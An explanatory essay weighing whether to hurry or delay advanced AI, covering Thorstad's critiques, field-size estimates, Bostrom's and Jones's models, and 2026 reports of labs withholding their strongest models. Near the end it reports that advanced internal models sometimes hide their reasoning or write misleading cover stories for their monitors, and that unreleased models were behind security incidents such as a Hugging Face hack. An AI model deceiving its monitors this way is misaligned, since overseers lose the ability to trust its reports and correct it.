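In *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), Thorstad adds that some calculations implicitly assume that one intervention lowers the risk in every future century. Others ignore the remaining risks or assume that future populations will be as large as possible. He also criticises the first step of the case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), arguing that AI is unlikely to improve itself at an accelerating rate, partly because ideas get harder to find and bottlenecks limit progress.

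His criticism of the mathematics mainly affects the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more important than anything else. One extra century would still include the lives of everyone now alive and several generations of their descendants. Jones's calculation is also unaffected, because it counts only people alive today. But if the distant future isn't counted, AI safety has to compete with causes such as malaria prevention, where the effects of extra money are much better known.

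### How many people work on AI safety?

If hundreds of thousands of people were already working on AI safety, one more person might add little. Estimates of the actual number vary with what they include.

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Garfinkel, 2018 | Probably fewer than 100, on safety or governance with very long-term effects in mind |
| *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, an earlier 80,000 Hours article | About 300 working directly on the problem |
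| A 2025 analysis that Qureshi cites | 1,100, at organisations that describe their work as AI safety |
| Qureshi, 2026 | A few thousand working on the most important risks |

The field has clearly grown, although changing definitions make it hard to say how fast. Qureshi still considers it neglected and points out that the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees. The comparison shows that the field is small, but it doesn't show how many people the field needs.

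Estimates of spending are even less certain. In the same 2025 talk, Jones guessed that AI companies and other organisations together might spend about $1 billion on safety, a hundredth of the amount he thought easy to justify. He did not base this on a survey. Companies' spending is also hard to classify, because work that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product.

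The AI safety field may remain too small because of poor incentives. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh argues that markets and governments are both likely to invest too little in reducing extinction risk. A country that makes the world safer pays the full cost, but most of the benefit goes to other countries and to people not yet born. AI companies face a similar problem, because one that slows down to be careful may lose customers to a rival.

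As the field grows, each extra person probably adds less. If every doubling of the field did the same amount of good, for example, growing from 100 people to 3,000 would make the next person about a thirtieth as useful. But better evidence about which risks are real and more chances to test solutions could offset some or all of that decline. A newcomer's value also depends heavily on the job. An engineer who finds a way to detect deception in models may contribute far more than someone who writes another general argument for taking the risk seriously.

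## Do the expected benefits favour hurrying or waiting?

If AI could bring a century of medical progress within a decade, as Amodei predicts, then every year without it means more deaths. About 62 million people die each year, mostly from ageing and disease. The case for caution is that a catastrophe would kill everyone alive and prevent the cures and all later benefits from ever arriving. A delay would only postpone those benefits, although people who die in the meantime would never receive them.

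### The break-even point for a one-year delay

Suppose AI would end all deaths from the day it arrived, and that the only other effect of waiting a year would be to change the risk of extinction. During that year 62 million people would die, while extinction would kill about 8.3 billion. Waiting would therefore save as many lives on average as it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by 62 million ÷ 8.3 billion, or 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.25%. Other assumptions would change the reduction needed.

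| Assumption | Fall in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|
| AI would end all deaths | 0.75 points |
| AI would prevent half of all deaths | 0.37 points |
| AI would give each person it saved 10 more years, while extinction would cost everyone 40 | 0.19 points |
| AI would end all deaths, and 8.3 billion future people also count | 0.37 points |
| AI would end all deaths, and 100 billion future people also count | 0.06 points |

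A delay can cause just as many deaths if AI's benefits arrive gradually. Suppose AI prevented 10% of deaths in its first year, 20% in its second, and so on until it prevented all of them. A one-year delay would then cause 6.2 million extra deaths in each of ten years, or 62 million in total. The break-even point falls if ordinary medicine would have saved some of those people by then, or if later deaths count for less. Someone who discounts the future by 3% a year would treat 62 million deaths in 30 years' time like 26 million today, and would need a fall of only 0.31 points to justify the delay. The delay would also cause fewer deaths if doctors and regulators used it to speed up trials, because the cures would then arrive less than a year late.

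Whether a year could make that much difference depends on how large the risk is. If it is 10%, safety researchers would have to remove about a thirteenth of it to justify the delay. If it is 0.38%, as skilled forecasters estimated in 2022, even removing all of it would not be enough on the assumptions in the first row. A delay could also raise the risk, for instance if careful companies waited while a careless one caught up.

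### What if future generations count?

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) used the number of people an advanced civilisation could support around other stars to estimate, conservatively, that humanity loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives with every second it delays settling the nearby galaxies. He nevertheless concluded that raising the chance of settling them at all matters more than settling them sooner, because galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could change the date of settlement only by years or decades. If the future would last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth as much as reaching it ten million years sooner.

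A total utilitarian wants the largest possible sum of well-being and gives people not yet born the same weight as people alive now. On that view, safety matters far more than speed, and Bostrom calculated that a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk would justify a delay of over 10 million years.

This number depends on humanity having a very long future. If later dangers would probably end humanity after about 1,000 years, as Thorstad's objection suggests they might, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of only ten years. Shulman and Thornley add in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments cannot base their policies on this kind of argument, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

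### What if only people alive today count?

On a "person-affecting" view, extinction is bad because it harms existing people, not because it prevents others from being born. Speed then matters much more, because existing people have to live long enough to benefit. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for someone who will otherwise die of heart disease.

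The simplest version of the argument assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy if the risk of extinction is below 97%, because even a 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to 42 years. If survivors would live only 60 more years instead of 1,400, the risk would have to be below 33%.

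These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom also calculates how long to wait if safety research steadily reduces the risk:

best delay = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

Here p is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after superintelligence. Roughly, people should keep waiting as long as another year lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than their risk of dying in that year. With Bostrom's values of 2.5% for m₀ and 0.07% for m₁, the formula gives these delays.

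| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting achieves little if research barely reduces the risk, and soon becomes unnecessary if research reduces it very quickly.

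However, these delays are probably too short. The model assumes a 2.5% annual risk of death, which matches an average of 40 remaining years, but only about 0.75% of people die each year because most of the world's population is fairly young. The model therefore greatly overestimates how many people would die during a short wait. With the real death rate, the eight-month delay in the table becomes roughly a decade.

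An average also hides conflicts between people's interests. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill has much more to lose from a ten-year wait than a healthy 20-year-old does. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, since they tend to have less time left and less to lose if it goes wrong.

In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he calls abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom replied in the LessWrong discussion of the paper that the person-affecting view is only one part of a plausible ethics, and not the view he would endorse overall. This is an important limit on the paper's result, because most people care at least somewhat about whether humanity continues after them.

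### How much risk is faster growth worth?

AI could also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) asked what risk of extinction would be acceptable if AI raised economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. The answer depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and if it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. The table gives the highest acceptable one-time risk.

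| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even unlimited wealth adds little well-being. In the model, a year of life at today's US living standards is worth 6 units of well-being, and infinite consumption would raise this only to 7. If incomes would otherwise never grow, that gain would justify at most a one-in-seven (14%) chance of losing the future. But ordinary growth would eventually provide much of the gain anyway, which halves the limit to 7.1%.

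Longer lives don't lose value the way extra income does. If AI halved the death rate, life expectancy in the model would rise from 100 years to 200. People would then be trading one risk of death against another, so they would accept a much larger chance of catastrophe. The case for taking risks with AI therefore depends far more on medicine than on income growth.

In one version of Jones's calculation, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk to about 91% if AI also halves the death rate. This need not contradict "Astronomical Waste", because the two works compare different choices. Jones compares using AI with never using it, which would deprive every later generation of longer lives. If people could use AI later instead, future generations would get both the longer lives and the lower risk. Jones accepts that it may be best to wait while the risk is still falling, so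 the table is no reason to take a 25% risk that a few years of research could reduce.

### Buying safety instead of waiting for it

More safety research each year would reduce the need for delay. In the table of delays, when the risk starts at 50%, removing 50% of it each year instead of 10% shortens the best wait from nine years to four.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* estimates how much reducing this risk would be worth to Americans alive today. In the main example, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over the next ten years, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy would be to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Counting as many future people as there are people today raises the best annual spending to 29.5% of GDP.

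Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending to reduce AI risk averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of them. In the remaining third, it was nearly always zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. The average depends on a guess about how effectively spending reduces risk. If spending were only a fifth as effective as in the main example, the best amount there would be zero.

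In a 2025 talk, Jones suggested taxing AI chips at something like ten times their price, both to slow AI down and to pay for safety research. Other countries could verify a chip tax relatively easily, which matters because each country would want proof that its rivals were slowing down too.

### Protective technologies and narrow medical tools first

People can also hurry some technologies and hold back others, an approach known as "differential technological development". Governments could pay for faster vaccine production, cleaner indoor air and software repair before anyone builds much more powerful general AI. They could also support narrow medical tools such as AlphaFold, which cannot seek power.

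If narrow tools succeeded, fewer people would die while waiting for general AI. If they prevented half of all deaths, a one-year delay would need to lower the risk of extinction by 0.37 percentage points to be justified, instead of 0.75. Bostrom gives a more extreme example, in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then expose them to less risk of death than waiting ten years does today.

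The main objection is that the largest gains may require general AI. AlphaFold sped up one step of research, while Amodei's forecast relies on a "virtual biologist" that can run whole projects. Slowing ageing would probably take many such advances. Bostrom also doubts that anything short of full general AI would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach patients worldwide.

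Clinical trials would slow general AI's treatments too, at least at first, so the objection is strongest for ageing and weaker for diseases that already have promising drugs in development. A more practical difficulty is that narrow biology tools could also help someone make a dangerous disease.

### Holding back the strongest models

In November 2026 the choice between hurrying and waiting became a practical one for the leading AI companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both had models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. More than two dozen sources described debates inside the companies, where some employees wanted to keep future models for internal use and others wanted to stop training new ones. Neither company had announced that it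 would permanently withhold its strongest models. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

This is close to the point at which Bostrom thinks a pause would be most useful. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build general AI quickly and then be ready to pause before deploying it widely. Researchers can learn more from testing the real system than from studying weaker ones, so a pause of months or a few years at that stage is often optimal in his models. But the advice works only if the tests are informative. According to Mills, the most advanced internal AI models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If testers cannot trust what they see, a short pause may reduce the risk much less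 than Bostrom assumes.

A company can withhold a model from the public and still get some of its benefits. An unreleased Claude model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and a company could use a private model to look for new drugs. Since the drugs would still need years of trials, keeping the model private for a few months might cause few extra deaths. But private use leaves much of the danger in place. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and Mills notes that unreleased models were responsible for serious security incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

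A company that pauses alone also gains little time, because its competitors are only months behind. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki proposed limits for the whole industry, using a shared measure called perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A common limit would reduce the pressure to race, but companies would have to agree on how to measure perplexity and find a way to catch cheating. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profits over safety.
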